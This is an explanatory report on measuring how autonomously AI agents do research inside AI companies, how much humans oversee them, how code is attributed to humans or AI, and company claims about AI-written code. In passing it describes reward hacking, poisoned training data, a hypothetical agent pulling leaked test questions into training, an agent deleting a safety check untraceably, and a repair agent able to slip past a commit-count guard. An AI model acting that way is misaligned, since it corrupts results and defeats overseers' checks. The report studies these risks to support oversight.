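# Measuring how independently AI systems do research inside AI companies, and how much humans review

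## AI agents in AI research and what overseeing them means

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of building and improving AI models, including research on their capabilities, safety and security. A few years ago people did nearly all of it by hand. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes how that changed inside the company. From 2023, staff copied snippets of code from chatbots into their text editors. From 2025, AI systems wrote and edited whole files. Now AI systems also run the code and delegate hours of work to other AI systems.

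The AI systems in this report are *AI agents*, which are AI models that work in a loop. Given an instruction, an agent takes a step with a tool, such as a terminal or a computing cluster, reads the result and chooses the next step, until it finishes or someone stops it. One instruction can set off hundreds of steps, and the person who gave it may see only the beginning and the end. This is why people want to measure how independently agents work and how much of their work humans still check. Such a measure counts different things at different stages of research, so we describe the research process first.

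### One research idea, from question to codebase

Suppose, as a typical example of AI research, that a researcher suspects her company's training text contains too many near-identical documents, and that a model would learn more from the same amount of computing if a filter removed them. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a first attempt by a research organisation to list the tasks of AI research, sorts more than sixty tasks into six categories and rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far AI automates it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) applies the list to the company's own agents and names the categories as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

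Someone has to decide that duplicates in the training data are worth investigating, and agents can help by proposing and ranking ideas. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on standard tests, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Still, OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its coding agents wrote, and said that people set its research priorities. Usually, people supply the goal and no longer need to supply the method, as Anthropic describes for its engineers. The researcher therefore types a few sentences asking an agent to build a filter, train one small model with it and one without, and report which does better.

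Her instruction starts a *run*, which is an agent's work from the instruction until it stops. The agent reads the existing data code, writes the filter, tries it on a sample and repairs what breaks. It may start other agents for parts of the job. The researcher can leave it to work or follow the log. *Human contact* is any point during the run when a person reads the agent's work or answers, approves or redirects the agent. A contact that changes what the agent does is an *intervention*. Skimming the log is only contact, but telling the agent to compare paragraphs instead of whole documents is an intervention. Interventions are still common on longer work. At OpenAI, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one.

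When the code is ready, the agent sends the two training jobs to the company's computers. The start of an experiment or training job is called a *launch*. It is a natural point to require *approval*, a human decision to allow an action before it happens. A company might let agents launch small experiments freely but require approval for anything that would use much of the cluster. Chan and colleagues propose that companies write these rules down as a permission list, which would state the human approval or review needed for each action, such as modifying production code or deploying a model. They caution that practice may not match the written rules, because managers grant exceptions easily or approve without much thought. Someone who approves a plan without reading it meets the formal requirement but adds no oversight.

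The next task is monitoring the job, which Epoch AI describes as catching problems while it runs and correcting them. Agents can do much of this. In a case that Anthropic reports, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, where a person would normally have needed two or three days. This is a single case that the company chose, and Chan and colleagues considered data on how well AI systems monitor training to be limited. The agent itself also needs monitoring, since a training job can appear to run normally while the agent in charge of it does something nobody wanted. Companies use *automated checks* for this, meaning software, often another AI model, that examines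 an agent's actions or output.

Suppose the filter removes so much text that the training job doesn't have enough data, and the agent adds more from another folder. That folder happens to contain the questions from the test that will be used to compare the two models. Both jobs finish, the model trained on filtered data scores clearly higher, and the agent draws a chart and writes a summary.

The researcher's task is now *review*, the examination of finished work for errors. The chart is correct, so to find the problem she would have to read the log of the run or think to ask what the filtered model had trained on. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. Testing beforehand is not enough either, because nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent could take. The paper concludes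 that people must supervise agents while they work. The duplicates case supports the first part of this argument better than the conclusion. Reading the log carefully the next morning would work just as well as supervising the run, because nothing has yet depended on the result. If the agent had deleted the original data, a review the next morning would have been too late to prevent the loss.

Finally, the agent proposes a *change*, an edit to the shared codebase that colleagues accept or refuse as a unit (programmers usually call it a pull request). At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can merge. When the company examined the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service, it found that such a reviewer would have caught roughly a third of them. In the duplicates case, neither a human nor an automated reviewer would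 find a problem in the change, because the filter's code works as intended and the fault lies in the data of the experiment that justified it. The filter then goes into the recipe for the company's next large model because of a false result. An error that passes every check and comes to light later, or never, is an *escaped defect*. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that a flaw in a trained model may never be detected, and that removing it means training the model again.

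The researcher chose the question and approved the launch, but she did not know what had happened in between. So it matters which parts of the process a company has handed over to AI. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) distinguish between executing work, reviewing it and making decisions. By decisions they mean setting the direction of research and authorising consequential steps. On their reading of the public evidence in November 2026, the leading companies had almost entirely handed over execution and were quickly handing over review, while people still set the higher-level directions and made the large decisions on training and deployment.

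### Demand, capacity and the oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define oversight more precisely than its everyday sense of supervision. An actor has oversight over the R&D process to the extent that the actor understands the process and exercises informed control over it to produce the desired outputs. Because the definition requires both understanding and control, an engineer who knows about the leaked test questions but can't stop the merge lacks oversight, and so does a manager who could stop it but doesn't know there is a reason to.

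How much of this a company needs is its *oversight demand*, which rises with the error rate of the work, with its volume and with what is at stake. *Oversight capacity* is the ability to meet that demand: the expertise to understand the work, together with the staff hours and monitoring tools for exercising control. What Chan and colleagues ultimately care about is the *oversight gap*:

oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

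The formula does not include capacity. Capacity limits what a company can achieve, but a company with good tools and employees who know how to use them may still skip the checking to save money or time, or out of negligence. The researcher who went to lunch instead of reading the log, for example, had the capacity to read it.

Nobody has a unit for any of these quantities. Chan and colleagues look at changes in demand rather than trying to determine the right absolute level, because people differ on how much speed or money they would give up for safety. It is therefore much easier to defend a claim that a gap has grown or shrunk at a given company than a claim about how big it is.

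Automation can shrink the gap between how much oversight is needed and how much is done. If agents write the code and run the experiments, researchers have more time to check the work, although Chan and colleagues concede that they might spend that time making models more capable, which would increase the need for oversight again. Agents also leave far more evidence than people do, in logs, written reasoning and records of the model's internal activity. Companies can monitor agents continuously, which would be impractical and intrusive with human researchers. Faster research may also produce better or cheaper automated oversight tools. Agents may eventually make fewer mistakes than people, which would leave fewer for reviewers to catch.

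The same paper lists more ways automation can widen the gap. The results of automated research may be hard to follow, for instance because they use unfamiliar mathematics, and an agent's errors may be harder to spot than a colleague's. Researchers who no longer work with the code lose the hands-on knowledge that lets them notice problems. They may also give agents instructions without supervising what follows. A company that needs fewer researchers has fewer people available to check anything, and if the number falls far enough, a handful of people whom few others can restrain will make the decisions about dangerous capabilities. Rapid progress also adds time pressure, which makes people careless.

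The need for oversight can rise at the same time. Agents may err more often than people because they lack the ability, because an attacker has tampered with their training data, or through reward hacking, where a model learns to score well on a task without doing it. They also produce more experiments, code and decisions per week, all of which need review. Each decision may matter more too, since in a period of fast progress the choice to build the next model could bring a larger jump in capability than it does today.

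Chan and colleagues present all of these as possibilities and do not claim to know the net effect. Of the separate mechanisms, volume has the best support. Anthropic states that human code review became a bottleneck once its staff began to push more code. Bodkin and colleagues think the quantity of agents' output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before agents produce anything experts can't understand. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) offers what it calls a small, first-hand illustration, an experiment in which agents produced work faster than researchers could check it, in a field the researchers knew well.

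On the loss of skill, Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) with developers who were learning a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average saved no significant time. These developers were learning something new, and an expert who hands over work she has done for years may keep her understanding for longer. The evidence from inside companies is mostly remarks, such as one Anthropic employee's comment that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, notes that most work on oversight is either conceptual or tests people on artificial checking tasks, and that research on how people oversee AI systems in real settings has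 only begun.

### Two laboratories with the same output

The speed of research and the size of the oversight gap are separate measures, and company announcements often report only speed. Two laboratories could use the same agents, each finish 40 experiments and merge 300 changes a week, and improve their models at the same rate, yet have oversight gaps of different sizes.

At Laboratory A, staff read the plan before every large launch and the complete logs of a random tenth of the runs. Whoever directed an experiment must be able to explain to a colleague, without an AI system's help, what the agents did and which data they used. At Laboratory B, agents write the plans, summaries and reviews, and a person approves each item based on the summary. When both laboratories run the duplicates experiment, the colleague at A asks where the extra text came from and the result is discarded, while B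 merges the filter.

Laboratories A and B have the same counts of experiments, changes and lines of code. Some speed measures would favour B. Laboratory A needs more people to do the reading, so its output per employee is lower, and an investor who compared the two on that figure would conclude that B was better run.

Speed affects oversight risk because more output means more to check, and faster progress may raise the stakes. But speed doesn't measure how much checking anyone did. If a laboratory doubles its output while its agents make half as many errors and its monitoring improves, its oversight gap may well shrink. Another laboratory's gap could widen in a year of flat output if the three people who understood the training code left.

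Greater independence also does not necessarily make research faster. Suppose Laboratory B stops requiring human approval. Its agents are now more independent, but research may go no faster because computing power was already limiting the experiments, a constraint that OpenAI names in its own account. Chan and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a company automates most research tasks but progress hardly accelerates because everything still waits on one human activity, such as setting the overall direction.

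For this reason their summary of fourteen proposed metrics has one column for AI progress and separate columns for oversight capacity, oversight achieved and oversight demand. The yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given test score is marked only under progress. Tests for misaligned behaviour, which is behaviour the developers did not intend, are marked only under oversight demand. A few metrics cover both progress and oversight, but through different questions. In a staff survey, for example, a company can ask how much faster people work with AI and how much AI helps them check things.

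Metrics that appear to measure oversight can mislead. Bodkin and colleagues regard the intervention rate as the closest published proxy for what staff understand, but they note that it does not distinguish people who step in because they have understood the code from people who keep asking for another attempt because the output failed. The two laboratories could therefore report identical rates. Chan and colleagues propose that companies record what share of AI-generated work turns out to have defects, broken down by how much review it received. This is the only one of their fourteen metrics that tracks the gap directly, but they acknowledge that it depends on somebody finding the defects. Laboratory A, which looks for defects, would log the leaked test questions, while Laboratory B would log nothing that week and have the cleaner record. An outsider could tell the two apart only by questioning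 staff about their own experiments, as Bodkin and colleagues suggest, or by planting a known flaw and seeing whether anyone catches it, as Pistillo and colleagues propose.

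## Attributing code and research work to humans or AI

A company needs a rule for attributing each piece of work to a person, an AI system or both before it can calculate the share of code that AI wrote, the minutes of human review per AI-written line, or the defect rate that Chan and colleagues propose. They list a system for tagging outputs this way among the things that companies still have to build.

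### One change, many AI shares

A rule for attributing work to humans or AI must first specify the unit of work to attribute. The smallest options are characters and lines of code. Programmers save their edits as *commits* in the project's history, usually using Git, and each commit has an author's name and a short message. A change may contain several commits, and an experiment may need several changes or none.

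Suppose the agent in the duplicates case writes a 300-line filter and saves it in two commits. The researcher rewrites 60 of those lines and commits her version. The agent then runs a formatter, a program that changes the layout of code but not what it does. The formatter breaks up long lines in the older code around the filter, which Git counts as 140 new lines, and the agent commits those too. The finished change has 440 new lines. To count characters, suppose also that each line of the filter has 40 characters and that the researcher replaced 10 characters in each line she rewrote.

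| Unit | Rule | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Who typed it, ignoring spaces and line breaks | 11,400 of 12,000 (95%) |
| Line | Who wrote the first version, leaving out the formatter's lines | 300 of 300 (100%) |
| Line | Who edited it last, leaving out the formatter's lines | 240 of 300 (80%) |
| Line | Who edited it last, with the formatter's lines as non-AI work | 240 of 440 (55%) |
| Line | Who edited it last, with the formatter's lines as the agent's work | 380 of 440 (86%) |
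| Commit | Whose account made it | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Change | AI wrote at least part of it | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Change | AI wrote all of it | 0 of 1 (0%) |
| Experiment | Who chose the question | 0 of 1 (0%) |

A company could truthfully report any of these figures. For a study of oversight, it makes sense to leave out the formatter's lines, because a formatter doesn't make decisions that a reviewer needs to check. The choice between first version and last edit is harder. Counting first versions measures how much typing the agent took over, while counting last edits measures how much of its text stayed unchanged. Neither count shows whether the researcher read the 240 lines that she left alone.

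The attribution rule also affects every ratio with AI output in the denominator. If a colleague spends 22 minutes reviewing this change, that is 5.5 seconds per AI-written line when the agent is credited with 240 lines, and 3 seconds when a cruder rule credits it with all 440. A company that switched to the cruder rule would seem to have cut its review time per AI-written line almost in half.

Even the kind of work that agents appear to do depends on whether one counts pull requests or commits. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million code repositories for traces of agents. One of the agents, Devin, both opens pull requests and commits directly. New features made up 45% of its classifiable pull requests but 21% of its commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. The two samples came from different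 sets of repositories, but Khosravani and Mockus doubt that this could explain such a large reversal.

### What logs record

An editor with AI completion suggests code as the programmer types, and she presses a key to accept it. The editor can log each acceptance with the number of characters or lines. The log is good for measuring how often people accept suggestions, but less good for measuring who wrote the final code. The programmer may accept ten lines and delete eight of them a minute later, which makes the AI share look too high. The log also misses code that she pastes from a chatbot or that an agent writes in a terminal outside the editor, which makes the share look too low. Only comparing the log with the finished code would show which error is larger.

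Agents keep fuller records, since a session log can contain the instruction, the agent's messages, the commands it ran and the edits it made, and so can show how the code came about. A draft technical standard by Birkholz and Heldt (2026) distinguishes file attribution, which covers what code was produced and by whom, from session records, which cover how it was produced. Some tools connect the two. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), every commit by the company's cloud-based agent since March 2026 has carried a link to the session log.

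Session logs go missing, though, especially when people use several tools. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) supervised agents as they wrote a 126,367-line computer-checked mathematical proof, described in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE*. The team later collected logs covering about 30 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, but about 6.5 billion of these had no date. Automated jobs that ran on GitHub over two months had kept no token counts, and the team had to remove repeated history from sessions copied from earlier ones to avoid counting it twice. The team wanted a complete record and published what it had. A company that starts keeping logs only when someone asks for a statistic will probably have a less complete record.

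### Labels on commits

Outside researchers rarely see session logs, so they mostly rely on labels in a project's public history. An agent may commit under its own account or add a line to the commit message naming it as co-author. Both labels are easy to count, but the absence of a label is only weak evidence that a human wrote the code.

Lu and colleagues describe a project that is a rare case in which it is known who wrote the code. Agents generated the code in all 2,778 commits, but only 788 commits (28.4%) had an agent's account or co-author label, so counting labels would have credited people with most of the commits. Git attributed 83.3% of the commits to human accounts, though some of those commits also named an agent as co-author. This happened because in the early months the agents ran on the researchers' own computers and committed under whatever name Git already had on file there.

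Searching for only one kind of label makes the undercount worse. In data up to the autumn of 2025, Khosravani and Mockus found 28,154 commits under the account of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Adding the labels in commit messages brought the total to 850,157, so searching by account alone would have found only 3.3% of them. Even the larger figure is a minimum, because it leaves out an unknown number of commits with no label.

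They also checked 495 detections by hand for accuracy. All 184 commits under agents' accounts in their samples were genuine. Labels in commit messages were correct in 75% of cases from 2025 and about 90% from 2026, although part of the rise comes from a corrected search pattern. Of 146 correct message labels, seven marked commits that a person had written with some help from the agent. So labels are fairly reliable when present, and the main problem is unlabeled work.

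Many projects use a squash merge, which combines all the commits in a change into one and can erase the agent's name. Khosravani and Mockus think this explains why OpenAI's agent Codex had 814,522 pull requests in another dataset but only 843 identifiable commits in theirs. Claude Code showed the reverse pattern, with 5,137 pull requests and 850,157 commits. Studies that count pull requests therefore cover largely different agents from studies that count commits.

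Whether a commit is labelled as AI-assisted often depends on a tool's settings. In April 2026 Microsoft changed a default in its editor Visual Studio Code, and It's FOSS reports that the editor then named Copilot as co-author of any commit with AI involvement, even if the AI had only completed a line. Microsoft did not mention the change in its release notes. heise online's *WTF* describes users who deleted the label by hand and found it restored in the commit message after publishing. A plot of labelled commits over those weeks would show a jump caused by the new default, even if AI use stayed the same.

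The amount of AI use that commit messages show also depends on the tool. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) examined 14,300 commits and found a clear statement of AI authorship or help in 29.5% of them. Among commits that mentioned an AI tool, the odds of such a statement were about 27 times as high for Claude as for Copilot. Most of the other commits only mentioned a tool, as in a message about adding support for Copilot, and AI may not have written them, so the 29.5% doesn't measure how often developers disclose AI help. But a team that switched from Copilot to Claude could appear to use far more AI because of the gap between the tools.

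Researchers also look at the names of *branches*, the separate lines of work on which programmers prepare a change. Bodkin and colleagues looked for firmer evidence that agents had worked on the branches named after them. They found it for 98% of Copilot branches and 95% of Codex branches, but only 49% of Cursor branches and 42% of Claude branches. The remaining branches could contain unlabelled agent work or the work of a person who chose the name for convenience.

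All of this evidence comes from public code. An AI company controls the tools its staff use and could require a label on every commit an agent makes, so its records may be much more complete. It would still have to decide how to attribute a line that both a person and an agent had worked on.

### A standard for labelling lines

*Agent Trace* (2026), from the AI code editor company Cursor, is a draft standard for recording whether humans or AI wrote each part of a codebase. A compliant tool saves a record with each revision of the code. The record lists ranges of lines and marks each as human, AI, mixed or unknown. It can also name the model and link to the conversation that produced the lines. To find out who wrote a particular line, a reader uses Git to find the revision that last changed it, then looks up the line's range in that revision's record. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026), an announcement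 by the maker of Devin, names Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's agent Jules among the standard's supporters.

In the duplicates change, Agent Trace would mark 240 lines as AI and the researcher's 60 as mixed. The mixed category covers both AI output that a human edited and human code that an AI edited, and the standard doesn't measure how much each contributed. A line where she corrected a spelling mistake gets the same mark as one where she replaced the formula. The formatter's 140 lines have no category of their own, since the standard's example mentions formatters only in an optional field for extra information.

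Reformatting can also obscure who wrote the code. If a formatter changes the layout of the agent's 240 lines next month, Git will show the formatter's revision as the last to change them, and that revision may have no record. The standard offers a digital fingerprint of each range for tracking code that moves, but a fingerprint of the exact text would usually stop matching once the layout changes. Cursor leaves it to each tool how to handle merges and other operations that rewrite a project's history. Deleted code is also hard to attribute because the ranges refer to lines that still exist, so an agent that removes a safety check leaves no line to mark.

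Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026), a consultancy's review of the Agent Trace standard, placed the standard in the "Assess" category and reported early interest from teams that need to trace changes. The standard is a clear improvement on a single co-author label for a whole commit, provided that tools write the records. It can't recover the history of code that people wrote without such tools.

### Guessing authorship from the code

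When code isn't labelled as human-written or AI-written, researchers can train a classifier to tell the difference. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) took functions, the small named blocks that make up a program, from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. One language model described each function in English, and another wrote a new function from the description. The classifier was trained on both the human originals and the AI versions. It estimated that AI contributed to 28% of the code of the most experienced developers and 41% of the code of newcomers to GitHub. But each training example was wholly human or wholly AI, whereas an agent's commit often mixes new code with a person's edits.

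In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) tested detection on realistic data. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established public repositories, removed the agents' labels and trained detectors to tell agents' commits from people's. Given a random agent commit and a random human one, the best detectors rated the agent commit as more likely to be an agent's 85.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

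Agents had made only 5.9% of the commits in the test. At the threshold the researchers chose, the best detector found half of the agent commits, but only a third of the commits it flagged were by agents. Out of 10,000 commits, 590 of them by agents, it would flag about 880, roughly 290 by agents and 590 by people. The true precision may be somewhat higher, because the dataset counts any commit without a recognised label as human. An earlier study that Horikawa and colleagues cite found agents' identifiers in 5% of supposedly human pull requests.

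The detectors also relied on rather superficial features, with most of the signal coming from the length of commit messages and the size of changes. The typical Claude Code commit message had 73 words, against 10 for people in the same repositories. When the researchers compared Claude Code's commits with human commits of similar size, the score of one of the main detectors fell from 0.786 to 0.543, barely better than guessing. The detectors also did poorly on agents missing from the training data. One trained without Claude Code's commits, using the threshold that worked for other agents, caught 0.5% of them.

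Such a detector can help a maintainer choose which commits to look at first. It is a bad way to estimate the share of a company's code written by AI, because the estimate could change when an agent starts writing shorter commit messages. In the same study, the detector, which was not changed, got worse at identifying Copilot's commits for several months as a standard phrase became rarer in Copilot's messages, then recovered as the phrase came back.

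### Contributions that leave no lines

Even a perfect record of who wrote each line would miss much of the research. The researcher in the duplicates case came up with the idea, which added nothing to the code. Someone also had to decide how similar two documents must be before the filter removes one, a single number that could determine whether the experiment succeeds. Interpreting the result may leave no trace in the code, although it determines whether the filter goes into the next model.

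A line count can understate AI's part in the work as easily as the human part. In the duplicates case, the most damaging decision was the agent's choice to add text from another folder, and that choice doesn't appear in the 440 lines of the change.

In the proof by Lu and colleagues, agents wrote all the code, so counting lines would attribute 100% of it to AI. People set the milestones and audited the definitions, and one of the mathematicians behind the original theorem checked the final statements. The work also produced 25 notes on differences between the published proof and the formal version. People decided whether to correct the paper or repair the code, and a wrong decision could have resulted in a valid proof of a theorem other than the intended one.

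Studies of programmers also find people contributing through instructions. *Between the Commits* (2026) traced a program written entirely by AI back to its user's instructions. It found that these instructions focused more on understanding the code, planning and asking for advice than requests in editor chats did. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study of agents' pull requests in which people guided the agent or enforced project conventions more often than they edited the code themselves.

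For each experiment, a company could record who proposed the question, chose the design, picked the settings, launched the jobs and interpreted the result. It would have to record this at the time, because after an hour of discussion with an AI agent, a researcher may not remember which of them first suggested the idea.

### Authorship, accountability and autonomy

Authorship is who produced the work, accountability is who must answer for it if something goes wrong, and autonomy is how much the agent decided without human contact. People often infer one from another, partly because of how commits are labeled. When GitHub's cloud agent completes a task, the commit lists Copilot as author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. Under the Visual Studio Code default of April 2026, Copilot was listed as the co-author. The co-author label can therefore refer to a person who wrote none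 of the code or a tool that finished one line of it, and it doesn't show whether anyone read the result.

A project can decide who is accountable for code without knowing whether a human or an AI wrote it. Horikawa and colleagues describe a contributor who proposed a change that added 8,770 lines across 95 files to an open-source media player. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, while the contributor said that AI had only helped with autocompletion. The commits had no agent labels, and the available evidence doesn't show who was right. The maintainer could still have asked the contributor to explain the code and take responsibility for fixing it.

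The share of code an AI writes can also differ sharply from how autonomously it works. If a researcher tells an agent what each line should do, then reads and approves that line before the next one, AI writes 100% of the code with almost no autonomy. Another agent might run overnight and change a single line, a number in the settings of a training job that then uses much of the company's cluster, and nobody would see the change until morning. A measure based on lines would rank the first case as far more automated, although the second is the one that should worry the company. The permission lists that Chan and colleagues propose are more useful here, because they don't depend on how much an agent writes.

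Labels can still help limit autonomy. In the proof project, agents automatically repaired changes that had failed a check, and a guard stopped them after five repair commits in a row. The guard recognised repair commits by a marker in the first line of the commit message and reset its count at any commit without the marker, so a repair agent that left it out could have continued past the limit.

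## What companies have said about AI-written code, 2024–2026

In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Pichai (2024), told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he put the share at around 30% in April 2025. On the *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) of Google's parent company, Alphabet, finance chief Anat Ashkenazi said that AI generated nearly half of all code. In *Cloud Next ‘26*, Pichai (2026) put the figure at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn.

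The table compares these figures with others from Anthropic and Microsoft. The statements by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, come from *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written* quotes Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao. Jacobs's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* gives the date of the Microsoft figure.

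| Date | Who gave the figure | AI share | What it covers | Left out or not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Pichai, Google | More than 25% | New code that engineers reviewed and accepted | Counting rule |
| Before February 2025 | Anthropic, looking back in 2026 | Low single digits | Merged code | Scripts and experimental code |
| April 2025 | Pichai, Google | Around 30% | New code | Counting rule |
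| April 2025 | Satya Nadella, Microsoft | 20–30% | Code in some projects | Other projects, counting rule |
| September 2025 | Amodei, Anthropic | "70, 80, 90%" | Code written at Anthropic | Counting rule |
| October 2025 | Amodei, Anthropic | 90% | Code on "many teams" | Other teams, counting rule |
| October 2025 | Ashkenazi, Alphabet | Nearly half | "All code" | Whether she meant new code only |
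| April 2026 | Pichai, Google | 75% | New code that engineers approved | Counting rule |
| Spring 2026 | Rao, Anthropic | "90%-plus" | Anthropic's code, with scripts and experiments | How he arrived at the estimate |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Over 80% | Lines merged to production | Scripts, experimental code, Claude's untraced lines |

### What Google counts

Pichai and Ashkenazi gave no counting rule, but Google published one for its code-completion tool. Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* divides the number of characters that engineers accept from the tool by the number they accept or type manually, excluding pasted characters. An engineer who accepts 300 characters, types 200 and pastes 500 would have an AI share of 60%, or 30% if the pasted text counted. AI supplied half of the characters at Google by this rule in mid-2024, a few months before Pichai announced a share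 of a quarter.

Code completion alone is unlikely to account for all of Google's 75%. In April 2026 Pichai described engineers directing groups of autonomous agents, whose code isn't accepted one suggestion at a time. Google may have broadened what it counts as AI-written, which would explain part of the rise. But the rise is probably real, since Anthropic's share rose even more steeply over a similar period.

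Google's percentage also covers the whole company, including products such as Search and Ads that have little to do with building AI models. The share at Google DeepMind, its AI lab, could be higher or lower.

On Alphabet's October 2026 call, Pichai said that teams working on Chrome, Ads and Search had used the new Gemini 4 Argon model to ship 35% more code with 30% fewer errors. These figures come from Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, which relies on another outlet for them and mentions no new share of code written by AI. If the 30% refers to total errors, errors per line fell by almost half. If it refers to errors per line, the total fell by about 5%. An error count is more useful than a code share for judging how much oversight is needed, provided that the teams looked for errors as hard as before.

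### Microsoft, Meta and other companies

Thubron quotes Nadella as saying that "software" wrote 20% to 30% of the code in Microsoft's repositories and some projects. Taken literally, this could include code from ordinary generators, which programmers used long before language models. Around the same time, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, forecast that AI would generate 95% of code within five years.

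Jacobs reports Meta's internal targets but no results. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta wanted agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups. For the first half of 2026, it expected 65% of engineers on some teams to use AI for more than 75% of the code they committed. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) describes Meta as aiming for levels similar to Google's. But a team could meet the 2026 target with AI writing only about 49% of its code, if all its engineers commit the same amount and the other 35% use no AI.

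Engineers with a target for the share of code written by AI can also increase that share by asking an agent for code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. Redwood Research raises the related possibility that Anthropic staff use Claude as much as possible to learn how to work with it and to test the company's product.

Thubron lists several more companies, including Airbnb at 60% and Snap at more than 65% of new code. The payments company Chime claimed that AI-assisted work rose in four months from 29% to 84% of the code it shipped. Thubron warns that some companies count new code, while others count shipped code or any AI-assisted work. The list has no share for OpenAI or Meta.

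### Anthropic's 80% and 90%

Anthropic's leaders have said that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code, while a company article from June 2026 puts the share at over 80%. The leaders' estimate includes scripts and experimental code, which a researcher may run once and throw away. The article's figure is the share of lines merged to production, the code that the company keeps and uses.

Anthropic calls the lower figure conservative for two reasons. Its attribution system misses some of the lines Claude wrote, which then count toward the remaining fifth. That fifth also includes auto-generated code and other material that nobody typed by hand, so people wrote only part of it.

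Suppose Anthropic merges 100,000 lines of code and traces 81,000 of them, or 81%, to Claude. If its system missed 4,000 of Claude's lines and ordinary programs generated 5,000, people wrote the remaining 10,000. Claude then wrote 85,000 of the 95,000 lines written by Claude or people, or 89%. Anthropic doesn't give the size of either correction, so these numbers only illustrate how much two honestly reported figures for the same code can differ.

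The production figure is less useful for studying AI research because it leaves out scripts and experimental code, where researchers do much of their work. In the duplicates case, it would count the filter once it was merged, but probably not the commands the agent used to copy in the leaked test questions. The leaders' figure includes such code, but it is only an estimate.

### Eight times as much code

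A typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines merged per engineer had stayed constant from 2021 to 2024. They began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as the models worked alone for longer.

Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. In March 2026 the company asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic suspects the true gain was somewhat lower.

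Part of the extra code comes from work that people would never have started. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years. But no manager would have assigned someone to it for that long, so Claude didn't save the company four years of labour.

If an engineer now merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude accounts for 80% of it, the other 20% is still 1.6 times everything the engineer merged in 2024. People are unlikely to be typing more code than they did before they had agents, and one employee reported writing none for about five months. Missed attributions and auto-generated code therefore probably make up a large part of the remainder. This estimate is rough because "over 80%" could mean a noticeably higher share, which would make the remainder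 smaller.

### Amodei's forecast

On 10 March 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said at a Council on Foreign Relations event (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025) that he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, or between June and September 2025. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all code. He did not specify whose code he meant or how to count it, and the percentage depends heavily on both.

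Amodei's forecast was wrong about the timing for merged lines at Anthropic. About seven months after he made it, Redwood Research estimated the company's average at around 50%, with about 90% on a minority of teams. Redwood relied on public statements and private conversations with employees, and had no access to the company's logs. It expected the forecast, under a reasonable reading, to come true nine to fifteen months after it was made. Anthropic's figure of over 80% came after fourteen months. The true share may have reached 90% by then, given the gaps in attribution, but the published figure doesn't establish that.

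The forecast is more accurate if all useful code counts, including scripts run only once. Redwood Research thought that by this measure, the share of Anthropic's code written by AI was probably closer to 90% than to 50% in October 2025, though it considered the share hard to measure and sensitive to what one includes.

Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether Claude now wrote 90% of all the company's code, Amodei narrowed the claim, saying it held for many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood Research criticises him for never clearly correcting the first statement, which journalists then repeated. Redwood would trust a figure more if it came from an official document that explained how it was measured. Anthropic's June 2026 article partly met that standard.

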